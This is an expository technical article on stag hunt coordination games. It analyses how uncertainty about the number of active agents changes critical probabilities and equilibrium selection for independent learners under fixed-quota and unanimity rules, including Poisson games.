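# Coordination Failure When Learning Agents Do Not Know How Many Others Are Active

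## The choice between a safe and a high-paying joint strategy

A coordination failure is an outcome in which every member of a group would do better if they all changed course together, but no member gains by changing course alone. Examples include bank runs and useful technologies that never catch on because too few people expect others to adopt them. The standard model is the stag hunt, in which each agent chooses between a safe action, whose payoff is the same whatever the others do, and a risky action, whose payoff is higher only if enough others choose it too. Both people and computer programs can settle on the safe action even when they would all earn more from the risky one.

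The choice is harder when an agent does not know how many others are present. An absent partner can neither help with the hunt nor spoil it, so it is not obvious in advance whether this uncertainty makes the risky action look better or worse.

The name "stag hunt" comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). In the passage, which *Evolutionary games on graphs* reproduces in translation, a hunting party can take a deer only if every hunter stays at his post. But a hunter who sees a hare pass within reach chases it, caring little that his companions lose their prey.

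### Two agents

The game needs only two agents, A and B. Each cell below lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B takes the risky action | B takes the safe action |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the risky action | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| A takes the safe action | 6, 0 | 6, 6 |

The numbers are illustrative. Dividing them by ten gives an instance of the game that *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) starts with. In that game, the safe action yields a fixed payoff between 0 and 1, and the risky action yields either 1 or 0.

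A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent can raise its expected payoff by changing its own strategy alone. If both agents take the risky action, either one's payoff would drop from 10 to 6 if it switched. If both take the safe action, either one's payoff would drop from 6 to 0. Both combinations are therefore equilibria. The two combinations in which only one agent takes the risky action are not, since that agent would gain 6 by switching to the safe action, and its partner would gain 4 by switching to the risky one. In a third equilibrium, each agent takes the risky action with probability 0.6. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, set it aside because it is very unstable, and learning pushes both agents away from it and towards one of the other two.

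Suppose now that A thinks B will take the risky action with probability x. The risky action then pays 10x on average and the safe action pays 6, so the risky action is the better choice once x exceeds 0.6. This threshold is the critical probability, written x\*. If H is the payoff when the risky action succeeds, F the payoff when it fails and S the safe payoff, the same comparison gives

x\* = (S − F) / (H − F).

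The payoff from failure matters even though no agent receives it in either pure equilibrium. Lowering F from 0 to −10 raises x\* from 0.6 to 0.8 and leaves both equilibrium payoffs unchanged. Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate this with a bet. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Declining costs you nothing, so x\* is 0.9, and they suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking to the other person.

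Game theorists compare the two equilibria by payoff dominance and risk dominance. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every agent more than the other equilibrium does. In the table this is the risky equilibrium, which gives each agent 10 rather than 6. An equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to take either action. Against such a partner, the risky action earns 5 on average and the safe action earns 6, so the safe equilibrium is risk-dominant. In general, the safe equilibrium is risk-dominant when x\* is above one half, and the risky equilibrium is risk-dominant when x\* is below one half. If the safe payoff were 4 instead of 6, both standards would favour the risky action.

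Peysakhovich and Lerer introduce the safe equilibrium as risk-dominant without qualification, but this holds only for some payoffs. A footnote in their paper also reverses the inequality.

In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) pooled data from eight earlier experiments with human players and found that neither standard on its own predicted when players would coordinate on the risky action, although they took it more often when x\* was lower. The definition of equilibrium does not determine which outcome to expect either, because each pure equilibrium is strict, meaning that an agent who deviates alone is worse off. The problem of explaining which equilibrium players or learners reach is called equilibrium selection.

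### More than two agents

Van Damme and Carlsson extend the game to any number of agents by letting the payoff of the risky action depend on the share of agents who take it. They assume that a larger share never lowers this payoff. The two pure equilibria remain. When agents are split between the two actions, an agent on the safe action gains by switching if the risky action currently pays more, and an agent on the risky action gains by switching if it pays less. Only the outcomes in which all agents choose the same action can therefore be stable, and everyone playing safe is stable as long as a lone agent taking the risky action would earn less than the safe action pays.

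Two different rules can determine how many others are "enough". Under a fixed quota, the risky action succeeds if a set number of agents choose it, however many are present. *Group size as selection device* (De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni, 2026) gives the example of a paid online platform for conversation in a foreign language, where subscribing is worth the cost if enough other people subscribe. Under the unanimity rule, the risky action succeeds only if every active agent (one that is present and acting in the round) chooses it. A group assignment in which every part is indispensable works this way, because one member's hours are wasted if any other member fails to deliver.

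The quota and unanimity rules coincide with two agents and a quota of two, but adding agents while the quota stays fixed makes the risky action easier to justify under the quota rule and harder under the unanimity rule. With the same payoffs of 10, 0 and 6, the risky action needs a 60 per cent chance of success. Suppose each of the other agents takes it independently with probability x. With three active agents, a quota of three and the unanimity rule both require x² to exceed 0.6, so the critical probability is about 0.77. With six active agents and a quota of three, an agent taking the risky action needs only two of the five others to join, and the critical probability falls to about 0.37. Under the unanimity rule it needs all five, and the critical probability rises to about 0.90.

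De Sinopoli and colleagues prove the same kind of reversal in a model where players do not know the size of the group. Their counterpart to the platform is a set of conspirators under questioning, for whom denial is worthwhile only if nobody confesses. Expecting a large group makes subscribing to the platform more attractive, but for the conspirators it makes confessing, the safe action, more attractive. An agent who turns out to be alone automatically satisfies the unanimity rule but can never meet a quota of two.

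The name "stag hunt" also covers games that fit neither description. *Generalized Social Dilemmas* analyses a version in which players who contribute nothing still share the proceeds once the quota is met. The seemingly safe action therefore has no fixed payoff, and players can free-ride. Results for such games need to be checked before they are applied to the other kinds of stag hunt.

Risk dominance also becomes ambiguous in larger groups. Van Damme and Carlsson compare four methods of selecting an equilibrium. With two agents, and if failure pays zero, all four switch from the risky to the safe equilibrium when the safe payoff passes half of the success payoff. With three agents under the unanimity rule, their formulas put the switch at 0.50, 0.38, 0.33 or 0.25 of the success payoff, depending on the method. Frankel's *Equilibrium Selection in Participation Games* (2024) explains much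 of this disagreement. He examined seven selection theories for projects that need a critical mass and found that in each one the agent chooses its best reply to a fictional distribution of how many others take part, but the distribution differs between theories.

### Why independent learners can end up on the safe action

An independent learner is a program that updates its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, from its own rewards and treats all other agents as part of the environment. It repeatedly acts, receives a reward, and makes actions that have earned high rewards more likely. It does not need to know the payoff table, and the learners never agree on a plan.

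If two such learners play the game in the table above and each starts by choosing at random, the risky action succeeds half the time. It earns 5 on average, while the safe action always earns 6, so each learner shifts slightly towards the safe action. Once each takes the risky action only 40 per cent of the time, the risky action earns just 4 on average, which strengthens the shift. Eventually both settle on the safe action and get 6 a round. A learner that then tries the risky action again gets 0, which reinforces its preference for the safe one. If both had started by taking the risky action 70 per cent of the time, it would have earned 7 on average, and they would have learned to choose it instead.

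Peysakhovich and Lerer describe the same mechanism for agents that hold explicit beliefs about their partner and choose the best reply. The agents converge on the risky action if both beliefs start above the critical probability, and on the safe action if both start below it. If one starts above and the other below, the result depends on the learning rule. A higher critical probability shrinks the risky equilibrium's basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points from which learning leads to that equilibrium.

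In a stag hunt, a player whose partner takes the risky action does best to take it too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. All players in a stag hunt prefer the same equilibrium, but doubt about the others is enough to make them settle on the worse one.

The outcome can also depend on how fast the agents learn, not just on the critical probability x\*. In *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, two simulated learners play a stag hunt without knowing the payoffs. When the risky action yields four times the safe reward if both choose it and nothing otherwise, x\* is 0.25. Both learners start with a 0.5 probability of choosing the risky action, well above x\*, yet the fastest learners settled on it in only about half of the runs, compared with about 90 per cent for much slower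 learners. At first, both learners choose the risky action together in only one round in four, so an early reward from the safe action can fix the fast learners' behaviour before they discover how much joint success yields.

The size of the loss from attempting the risky strategy alone also matters. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) proves that policy-gradient learners, which adjust their action probabilities to raise expected reward, are very unlikely to find the risky equilibrium when that loss is large. The learning rule can also reverse the result. In *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one rule led to the safe equilibrium of a two-stage stag hunt, while a rule built to favour efficient outcomes led, in theory, to the risky one. All of these results concern two agents, with no uncertainty about whether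 the partner is active.

### What the agents know about the number

Number uncertainty means that an agent does not know how many agents are active when it chooses. This is a case of what *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) calls incomplete information, in which agents lack common knowledge of the game they are in. Agents can lack that knowledge in several ways, with different consequences. In a language club with ten members, for example, each member might turn up independently with the same participation probability, q.

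| Condition | In the language club |
|---|---|
| The number is known | Everyone sees that seven members are present, and then chooses |
| The number is unknown, its distribution is known | Everyone knows that q is 0.7, and knows that the others know it, but cannot see who has come |
| Agents hold a wrong distribution | Everyone reckons with 0.7, while the true value is 0.4 |
| Agents hold different beliefs | Some members reckon with 0.9 and others with 0.5 |

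Most experiments belong in the top row. For instance, Kim, Min and Wooders, in *Viable Nash Equilibria*, had people play participation games with different group sizes, success thresholds and safe payoffs, and the players knew the size of their group. Myerson's *Population uncertainty and Poisson games* (1998) belongs in the second row because it defines equilibrium for games in which the number of players is random.

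A wrong distribution is a form of misspecification, which means that the situation agents were trained for, or believe they are in, differs from the one they face. Differences in belief can involve the same kind of error. In the club, if everyone has the same evidence about a single true q but they hold different beliefs about it, at least one of them must be wrong. Beliefs can also differ without anyone making an error. In the main model of De Sinopoli and colleagues, each player receives a slightly noisy signal of the expected group size and reasons correctly from it, but the signals differ, so the beliefs do too. Each player then has to consider what signals the others may have received.

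An independent learner may have no explicit belief about how many agents are active. It instead relies on the mix of rounds it trained on. If attendance varied with q at 0.7, its average reward for the risky action reflects well-attended and poorly attended rounds in the proportions that q produced. If q then changes, the learner is left with behavior suited to the old attendance. This follows from how such learners update and is not an experimental finding.

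The question is whether separately trained learners in a stag hunt settle on the risky action more or less often when they do not know how many agents are active, and how much the answer depends on the success rule and on which of the four conditions holds. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly with independent learners. Calculations can show which action has the higher expected payoff for given beliefs, and theorems show what fully rational players would do, but a learner may not act as either predicts. Experiments with people show how they choose under uncertainty, but people reason about one another in ways that simple learners do not. Some experiments with learning agents use stag hunts with a known number of learners, and others vary the number of agents in other kinds of games.

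## How number uncertainty changes when the risky action pays

Suppose that two agents play the game with payoffs of 10 for joint success, 0 for failure and 6 for the safe action, but B is active in only four rounds out of five. A has to choose without knowing whether B is active. If the risky action needs two agents, it fails when B is absent, just as it does when B plays safe. It therefore succeeds with probability 0.8x, where x is again the chance that B takes it when active, and it pays better than the safe action only if x exceeds 0.75, compared with 0.6 when B is always active. If the risky action needs only the agreement of everyone present, A can succeed alone when B is absent. The probability of success is then 0.2 + 0.8x, and the critical value of x drops to 0.5.

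Larger groups follow the same pattern, with some complications. Figures below without a cited source are original calculations from the rules of the game, not experimental results. They show which action has the higher expected payoff. Using them to predict behaviour requires assuming that learners gradually shift towards that action, which real learners do only approximately.

### A formula for the fixed quota

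Each of N potential agents is active with probability q, independently of the others. The safe action yields a payoff of v. The risky action yields 1 if at least m active agents choose it and 0 otherwise.

An active agent that takes the risky action fills one of the m places itself and needs m − 1 of the other N − 1 agents to fill the rest. Each of those others helps only if it is active and also takes the risky action, which has probability q times x. The number of helpers therefore behaves like the number of heads in N − 1 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability qx. Statisticians write this binomial distribution as Bin(N − 1, qx), and the expected payoff of the risky action is

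P(Bin(N − 1, qx) ≥ m − 1).

Only the product qx appears. An agent has the same prospects whether the others are always present and willing half the time, or present half the time and always willing. Van Damme and Carlsson prove that an expected payoff of this kind never falls as the others become more willing, so there is a single value of the product at which the risky action starts to pay better than the safe one. If everyone is always active, that value is the critical probability itself. If not, the agents who do turn up must be more willing to make up for those who do not:

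x\* at participation q = (x\* with everyone active) / q.

At q = 0.8, every critical probability rises by a quarter. If a critical probability then exceeds 1, the risky action is not worthwhile even when every other agent is willing to take it, and the risky equilibrium disappears. The safe equilibrium never disappears in this way, because an agent who takes the risky action alone cannot meet a quota of two or more, however many others are active.

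### Four agents and a quota of three

With four potential agents, a quota of three and a safe payoff of 0.4, an active agent who takes the risky action needs at least two of the three others to take it too. If each of them does so with probability y = qx, the probability that at least two do is 3y²(1 − y) + y³ = 3y² − 2y³, which equals 0.4 at y = 0.433. The critical probability x is therefore 0.433 when everyone is active and 0.433/0.8 = 0.541 when q is 0.8.

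| Participation probability q | Critical probability x\* | Risky payoff if x = 0.5 | Risky payoff if all active agents take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.433 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.9 | 0.481 | 0.425 | 0.972 |
| 0.8 | 0.541 | 0.352 | 0.896 |
| 0.6 | 0.722 | 0.216 | 0.648 |
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.156 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | none | 0.104 | 0.352 |

Untrained agents that choose at random start at x = 0.5. If everyone is active, the risky action yields 0.5 and the safe action yields 0.4, so the agents shift towards the risky action. The shift speeds up as the risky action's payoff rises, reaching 0.648 at x = 0.6. At q = 0.8, the risky action yields only 0.352 at x = 0.5, so the agents shift towards the safe action. This lowers the risky action's payoff further, to 0.242 at x = 0.4. The agents should end up with 0.4 a round, although they would earn 0.896 if they all took the risky action.

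The switch comes at q = 0.866, where the critical probability passes 0.5. For q between 0.433 and 0.866, the risky equilibrium still exists and has a higher payoff than the safe one, but agents that begin at random move away from it. Below 0.433, the risky equilibrium no longer exists.

These predictions leave out the noise in early rewards. That noise misled the fast learners in *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination*, and irregular attendance would probably make it worse. Differences in attendance between agents matter much less. If the three others are active with probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the risky action's expected payoff at x = 0.5 is 0.350, compared with 0.352 if each is active with probability 0.8.

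A similar calculation applies to blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many independent computers keep up to date. *Blockchain Participation Games* (Chaidos, Kiayias and Markakis, 2023) models users who decide whether to run the software, at a cost, before a random draw determines which of them may contribute. The ledger advances and contributors receive a reward only if enough eligible users contribute. If users care only about the reward, this is a stag hunt with a fixed quota, and the chance of meeting the quota has the same binomial form.

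The timing makes the risky action less attractive, however, because users incur the cost before they know whether they will be active. With a cost of 0.4, a reward of 1 and q = 0.8, a user collects the reward in at most four rounds out of five, so the probability of meeting the quota must be 0.5 instead of 0.4 to cover the cost. In the four-agent example, this raises the critical probability from 0.541 to 0.625.

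Chaidos and colleagues suggest setting q so that the expected number of eligible users is two to three times the quota. In a large pool, this would put the critical probability near one half or one third, because the quota is almost sure to fill once the expected number of willing, eligible users is clearly above it. The four-agent example has a much smaller margin, with an average of 3.2 active agents for a quota of three.

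In the game studied by Chaidos and colleagues, nobody taking part remains an equilibrium for any quota above one. They regard this equilibrium as an artefact of the definition that is remote from practice. Zhang (2026), in *Blockchain Participation Games with Upfront Contribution Commitment*, treats it as a real coordination problem. Rewards that depend on success cannot remove it, because one user's commitment never reaches the threshold on its own, so Zhang suggests coordinating entry or paying for preparation in advance. Zhang's view fits newly trained learners better because, unlike users of a working blockchain that already has many participants, learners that start at random have no established participation to join.

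### Seeing the number and not seeing it

In the four-agent example, lowering q makes the number of active agents vary from round to round and leaves the agents unaware of that number when they choose. We can isolate the effect of not knowing by comparing them with agents that can count who is present and learn a separate habit for each number.

When q is 0.8, all three other agents are active in 51.2 per cent of an active agent's rounds, two are active in 38.4 per cent, and fewer than two in 10.4 per cent. If x is 0.5, the risky action succeeds half the time when four agents are active. When three are active, both others must join, so it succeeds a quarter of the time, and with fewer than three it always fails. The 0.352 in the table is the average of these success rates, weighted by how often each case occurs.

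When the safe action pays 0.4, agents that can count how many are active learn to take the risky action in rounds of four and play safe in all others, earning 0.707 on average. Agents that cannot count observe only that the risky action pays 0.352 on average, so they learn to play safe in every round and earn 0.4, about 43% less.

With a lower safe payoff of 0.3, however, number uncertainty helps. Agents that can count still learn the risky action only in rounds of four, because in rounds of three it pays 0.25 at the start, and they earn 0.658 on average. For agents that cannot count, the risky action pays 0.352 on average at the start, which is more than 0.3, so they learn to take it every time and earn 0.896. Its higher initial payoff in rounds of four keeps them taking it in rounds of three, where it also works once everyone has learned it. Number uncertainty can therefore prevent a coordination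 failure as well as cause one, even under a fixed quota. The comparison assumes that what the counting agents learn in rounds of four does not carry over to rounds of three.

### Fewer agents or more uncertainty

A fall in q from 1 to 0.8 also reduces the average number of other active agents from 3 to 2.4, so isolating the effect of uncertainty requires keeping that average fixed. Suppose one agent is certain that three others are active, while another thinks one and five are equally likely. Both expect three others on average.

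Suppose each of the others takes the risky action with probability 0.5, and the quota requires two of them. If an agent knows there are three others, the risky action succeeds with probability 0.5. If it instead thinks one other and five others are equally likely, the chance of success falls to 0.406, the average of 0 with one other and 0.8125 with five. Uncertainty alone therefore makes the risky action less attractive, and with a safe payoff of 0.4 it raises the critical probability from 0.433 to 0.490.

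Uncertainty helps if the quota requires four others. Three others can never be enough, but five are enough with probability 0.1875, so the overall chance is 0.094 instead of zero. Uncertainty also creates a risky equilibrium. The risky action pays 0.5 if everyone takes it, compared with 0.4 for the safe action, but the agents move towards this equilibrium only if the others are willing with a probability above 0.831.

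The difference comes from how the chance of success grows with the number of others. When the agent needs two helpers, going from three others to five adds about 0.31 to that chance, while going from three to one removes 0.5. When it needs four helpers, the chance is already zero with three others, so going to one cannot lower it, while going to five raises it. By Jensen's inequality, spreading a quantity around a fixed average lowers the mean of anything that levels off as the quantity grows and raises the mean of anything that accelerates.

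Peña and Nöldeke (2016), in *Variability in group size and the evolution of collective action*, prove a theorem about cooperation based on this rule. They study a large population in which the action with the higher payoff, out of two, spreads. The effect of making the group sizes that individuals experience more variable around the same average depends on how the gain from switching to cooperation changes with the number of others in the group who cooperate. More variability promotes cooperation if each additional cooperator adds at least as much to this gain as the one before, and inhibits it if each adds no more than the one before. These results hold for any process whose direction depends only on which action has the higher average payoff, so they also apply to idealised learners.

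In a stag hunt with a quota of two, the first willing partner provides the whole gain and further partners add nothing, so the theorem implies that variability always hurts. At x = 0.5, replacing three certain others with one or five lowers the chance of success from 0.875 to 0.734. With a higher quota, the gain stays flat, jumps once and then stays flat again as willing partners are added, which fits neither condition of the theorem. Peña and Nöldeke note that this is true of many games with intermediate thresholds, and that only an explicit calculation can then show whether variability helps or hurts. For example, if an agent needs three others, having one or five others instead of a certain three raises its chance of success when x is below about 0.77 and lowers it when x is above that.

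Even the average and variance of group size together do not always determine the result. Peña and Nöldeke give two distributions that both have an average of 4 and a variance of 2.4. In the first, groups have two, four or six members with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. In the second, they have three, four or seven members with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Peña and Nöldeke found that the two distributions lead to different levels of cooperation in a game where one volunteer is enough. In the stag hunt with a quota of three, the risky action succeeds at x = 0.5 with probability 0.444 under the first distribution and 0.428 under the second. If the safe payoff were 0.435, agents that start by choosing at random would reach opposite equilibria under the two distributions.

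Brännström, Gross and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences of fluctuating group size for the evolution of cooperation*, also found that the effect depends on the payoffs. In one simulation, where players chose how much to contribute, a population that always played in pairs split into high and low contributors, but a population that played in groups of one or three with equal probability did not. Those payoffs allow free-riding, so the result does not transfer to the stag hunt, but it also counts against any general rule that uncertainty helps or harms cooperation.

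Nearly all the damage in the four-agent example comes from having fewer agents, not from uncertainty about their number. When each of the three potential others participates with probability 0.75, the critical probability rises from 0.433 to 0.577. Adding a fourth potential other brings the average number of active others back to three, and the critical probability falls to 0.439. Uncertainty adds little here because independent participation does not spread the number very widely. The spread is much wider in the case where either one or five others are active.

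Peña and Nöldeke, in *Group size effects in social evolution*, find the same effect in a broader class of games in which payoffs do not depend directly on group size. In larger groups, cooperation begins to spread from a lower share of cooperators, so a wider range of starting points leads to more cooperative outcomes. This class includes a stag hunt with a fixed quota but not one with a unanimity rule, because under unanimity the number of willing agents needed for the risky action to pay off grows with the group.

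### The reversal under unanimity

Under the unanimity rule, another agent spoils the risky action only if it is active and plays safe, which has probability q(1 − x). The risky action succeeds if none of the N − 1 others does this:

(1 − q(1 − x))^(N − 1).

The participation probability q now multiplies the others' probability of choosing the safe action, 1 − x, instead of their probability of choosing the risky one, x. With four potential agents and a safe payoff of 0.4, the risky action is at least as good as the safe one if the probability that each of the other three is inactive or chooses the risky action is at least 0.737, the cube root of 0.4. The critical value of x is therefore 0.737 if everyone is active. At q = 0.8, it falls to 0.671, because an agent can tolerate a 1 − x of up to 0.263/0.8 = 0.329. Agents that start at x = 0.7 should move to the safe action if all four are always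 active, since the risky action's expected payoff is 0.343. At q = 0.8, that payoff rises to 0.439, so they should move to the risky action.

Under the fixed quota, low participation removed the risky equilibrium, which vanished when q fell below 0.433. Under unanimity, the risky equilibrium always exists because the risky action succeeds whenever every active agent takes it, but the safe equilibrium vanishes when q falls below 0.263. An active agent is then so likely to be alone that the risky action has an expected payoff above 0.4 even if all the others would play safe.

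Part of this advantage comes from letting a lone agent succeed. If the hunt succeeds only when at least two agents are active and all of them join, the critical probability at q = 0.8 rises from 0.671 to 0.677. The change is small because an active agent is alone in only 0.8 per cent of its rounds. At low participation the change would be large, and the safe equilibrium would survive.

The effect of absences depends on whether the risky action requires everyone present or all four potential agents. Under the first rule, unanimity, absences at q = 0.8 reduce the critical probability to 0.671. Under the second, a fixed quota of four, the success probability is (qx)³, and the same absences raise the critical probability to 0.921.

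Van Damme and Carlsson analyse a variant of Rousseau's stag hunt that shows why desertion differs from absence. Each hunter has a small independent chance, ε, of meeting a hare so tempting that he leaves his post, and a single departure ruins the hunt. The remaining hunters can sustain the hunt only if (1 − ε)^(n − 1), the chance that none of a hunter's n − 1 companions leaves, is at least as large as the safe payoff. For any fixed ε, this condition fails once the party is large enough. With four hunters and ε = 0.2, a hunter's three companions all stay with probability 0.512, which is also the probability that they are all present when q = 0.8. The difference is that a desertion ruins the hunt, while an absence does not under unanimity.

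Under unanimity, more uncertainty about the number of others also favours the risky action if the average stays the same. With exactly three others, the risky action succeeds with probability x³. If there are equally likely to be one or five others, the probability is (x + x⁵)/2, which is higher for every x between 0 and 1 because having two fewer others raises the chance of success more than having two more lowers it. With a safe payoff of 0.4, the critical probability falls from 0.737 to 0.667. This follows from another result by Peña and Nöldeke, who prove that more variability in the group sizes individuals experience promotes cooperation in the "weakest-link" stag hunt, which is another name for the unanimity game.

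As with the quota, ordinary absences have most of their effect by lowering the average number of active others. At q = 0.75, the critical probability is 0.649 with three potential others. Adding a fourth restores the average to three and raises the critical probability to 0.727, close to the 0.737 for three certain others.

### Why an active agent should expect a larger group

All the comparisons above use the active agent's belief about how many others are present. An outsider who watches the rounds should generally hold a different belief. Suppose that each round has either two or six active agents, with equal probability, drawn at random from a pool of six. The outsider gives six active agents a probability of 0.5. But any given agent is active in every round of six and in only a third of the rounds of two. Over 100 rounds of each kind, it takes part in about 133, of which 100 have six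 agents. When active, it should therefore give a group of six a probability of 0.75.

Large groups have more places, so the chance that an active agent is in a group of size s is proportional to s times the frequency of such groups. Brännström and colleagues and Peña and Nöldeke both include this weighting in their models. Peña and Nöldeke also give the average group size that individuals experience, which is μ + σ²/μ when groups have mean size μ and variance σ². In the example, this is 4 + 4/4 = 5, whereas an outsider expects 4.

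Milchtaich notes in *Random-Player Games* that when some players' participation depends on that of others, being chosen to play gives a player information about how many others are playing and who they are. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (2024) therefore uses separate distributions in its model of political protest for the size of a group and for the number of other members that someone in the group should expect.

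If agents are active independently of one another, as in the qx formula, an agent learns nothing about the others from being active itself, but it still has to count itself. With four potential agents and q = 0.8, an outsider expects 3.2 active agents, while an active agent expects 2.4 others, or 3.4 in total. Using Bin(N − 1, qx) instead of Bin(N, qx) accounts for this. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2021) discuss the one exception, Poisson games, in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*. In these games, an active player's belief about the other players matches an outsider's belief about the whole group.

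The distinction can reverse the effect of uncertainty. The table compares an agent that always has three others with it, an agent that considers one or five others equally likely, and an agent in a world where groups of two and six are equally common. The safe payoff is 0.4 in all three cases.

| What the active agent should expect | Critical probability, quota of three | Critical probability, unanimity |
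|---|---|---|
| Three others for certain | 0.433 | 0.737 |
| One or five others, equally likely | 0.490 | 0.667 |
| One other with probability 0.25, five with probability 0.75 | 0.330 | 0.773 |

When actual group sizes vary more around an average of four, the risky action becomes easier to justify under the quota and harder under unanimity. The opposite happens when the agent's own belief about the number of others spreads out around three. The results differ because more variable group sizes also put the typical agent in a larger group, and here the effect of size outweighs the effect of uncertainty. Peña and Nöldeke found a similar reversal in their game with a single volunteer. In their example, the stable level of cooperation fell as actual group sizes became more variable around an average of five, but it rose when they held the average experienced size at five instead.

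An independent learner gives large groups the right weight without having to reason about group sizes, because it receives rewards only in the rounds in which it is active. Someone predicting its behaviour from a log of group sizes is more likely to get the weights wrong. Suppose that, under the quota of three, an observer saw equally many groups of two and six and weighted them equally. The observer would put the critical probability at 0.490 and expect learners that start at x = 0.4 to settle on the safe action. But in the rounds those learners play, the risky action would initially yield an average reward of 0.497, and they should learn to take it.

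## Game theory with a random number of players

The arithmetic is easy with a pool of four potential agents, each active with probability q, but every agent has to know the pool's size. Myerson dropped this requirement in his games with population uncertainty, where the players share only a probability distribution over the number of players. If there are several types of player, such as large and small investors, the distribution covers the number of each type. Players of the same type have no known features that distinguish them, so nobody can expect one to behave differently from another. An equilibrium therefore gives each type a single strategy, which may be randomized.

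An active player also has to work out how many others to expect. If a round has k players with probability μ(k), and E players on average, then Cominetti and colleagues give the probability of k others as

(k + 1) μ(k + 1) / E.

This is the rule that an active player should expect a larger group, written as a formula.

### Poisson games

In a Poisson game, the number of players follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many of a large number of independent, unlikely events occur. If n is the average, the probability of exactly m players is e^(−n) n^m / m!. Putting this into the formula for an active player's belief gives a probability of e^(−n) n^k / k! for k others, so an active player's belief about the number of others is the same as an outsider's belief about the total. If an outsider expects three players, for example, an active player expects three others. This happens because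 a player is more likely to be in a large group but must leave itself out of the count, and these two effects cancel exactly. Myerson calls this property environmental equivalence, and only the Poisson distribution has it.

In a Poisson game, the numbers of players taking each action are also independent. Learning that three players took the risky action therefore gives no information about how many played safe, whereas in a group of exactly seven it would imply that four did. If each player takes the risky action with probability x, the number of others who take it is Poisson with mean nx, and the number who play safe is Poisson with mean n(1 − x).

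This makes critical probabilities easy to calculate. With a safe payoff of 0.4 and a quota of three, an agent needs at least two willing others, and it has a 40 per cent chance of finding them when nx is 1.376. Under the unanimity rule, it must meet nobody who plays safe, which has probability e^(−n(1 − x)). This equals 0.4 when n(1 − x) is 0.916. The table compares the results for an average of three others with those for smaller pools. All its figures are original calculations.

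| Other active agents | Critical probability, quota of three | Critical probability, unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three | 0.433 | 0.737 |
| Four potential others, each active with probability 0.75 | 0.439 | 0.727 |
| Poisson with mean three | 0.459 | 0.695 |

Cominetti and colleagues prove that a game with many potential players, each active with a small independent probability, approaches a Poisson game. They also prove that the probability of any event concerning how many players choose an action differs from its Poisson value by at most the largest participation probability. If no player participates with probability above 0.01, the error is therefore at most one percentage point. For a small pool with high participation probabilities, the bound is too loose to be useful. With four potential agents and q = 0.8, the risky action succeeds with probability 0.896 when everyone is willing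 to take it, compared with 0.692 in a Poisson game with the same average of 2.4 others.

*An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games* (Ioannou and Makris, 2019) offers a practical case for the Poisson assumption. Suppose orders to sell a currency must reach the central bank by a deadline. The more people call, the less likely any one call is to get through the busy switchboard, so the number of orders that arrive is roughly Poisson. Myerson, who had elections in mind, reviewed in a working paper on a costly voting game how assuming a known set of voters can make the analysis both more complicated and less realistic.

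These games assume that players share a distribution over the number of players. Independent learners do not start with one, although their rewards reflect how often each group size occurs. Separately trained learners may also adopt different strategies. Poisson games probably fit large, open populations better than a few learners trained together.

### When few players are likely

Makris (2006), in *Complementarities and Macroeconomics*, modelled coordination problems such as currency attacks and the adoption of innovations as Poisson games. According to De Sinopoli and colleagues' summary of the published result, these games have a unique equilibrium if the expected population is small enough.

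Ioannou and Makris also tested Poisson games on people. They describe a version in which each player can pay a non-refundable fee for a larger reward, which arrives only if enough players pay. If the fee divided by the reward exceeds the probability that enough players are present, nobody pays in equilibrium. Otherwise, there are several equilibria.

Under a quota, a project can succeed only if enough agents are active. Take the example with a quota of three and a safe payoff of 0.4, where n is the known average population size. If every active agent is willing to take the risky action, its success probability reaches 0.4 when n is 1.376. Below that, the safe action is better whatever the others intend to do, so the better equilibrium, in which everyone takes the risky action, disappears. Above it, both equilibria exist however large n grows, because an agent taking the risky action alone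 still cannot meet the quota. Under unanimity, a small population leaves only the risky equilibrium, in this example when n is below 0.916, as low participation does in a fixed pool.

In Makris's result, players don't need to predict one another because one action is better whatever the others do. A learner that estimates its average rewards accurately would gradually move to that action from any starting point.

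### Enthusiasts, sceptics and the undecided

De Sinopoli and colleagues add agents who never deliberate, which they call automata. Some always take the risky action and others always take the safe one. In the language platform example, these are enthusiasts, who will subscribe regardless, and sceptics, who never will. A randomly picked agent is an enthusiast with probability r, a sceptic with probability s, and an undecided agent, who chooses whether to subscribe, with probability p = 1 − r − s.

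The safe action yields a fixed payoff v between 0 and 1. The risky action's payoff rises from 0 to 1 in one or more steps as more of the other agents take it, and a single step corresponds to a fixed quota. If undecided agents take the risky action with probability x, the number of others taking it is Poisson with mean n(r + px). The risky action's expected payoff always increases with this mean, so it equals v at exactly one value of the mean.

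On the platform, subscribing pays 1 if at least one other person subscribes and 0 otherwise, while staying out pays 0.6. Five agents in seven are undecided, one in seven is an enthusiast and one in seven a sceptic. Subscribing beats staying out if the chance of finding nobody is below 0.4, which requires an average of more than 0.916 other subscribers. How many people must be expected before this happens depends on what the undecided do:

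- If all of them subscribe, the average number of other subscribers is 6n/7, which reaches 0.916 at n = 1.069. In a smaller expected population, an undecided person is better off staying out even if everyone who might subscribe does so.
- If none of them subscribe, only the enthusiasts are left. The average is n/7, which reaches 0.916 at n = 6.414. In a larger expected population, an undecided person is better off subscribing even if no other undecided person does.
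- Between 1.069 and 6.414, all the undecided staying out and all of them subscribing are both equilibria.

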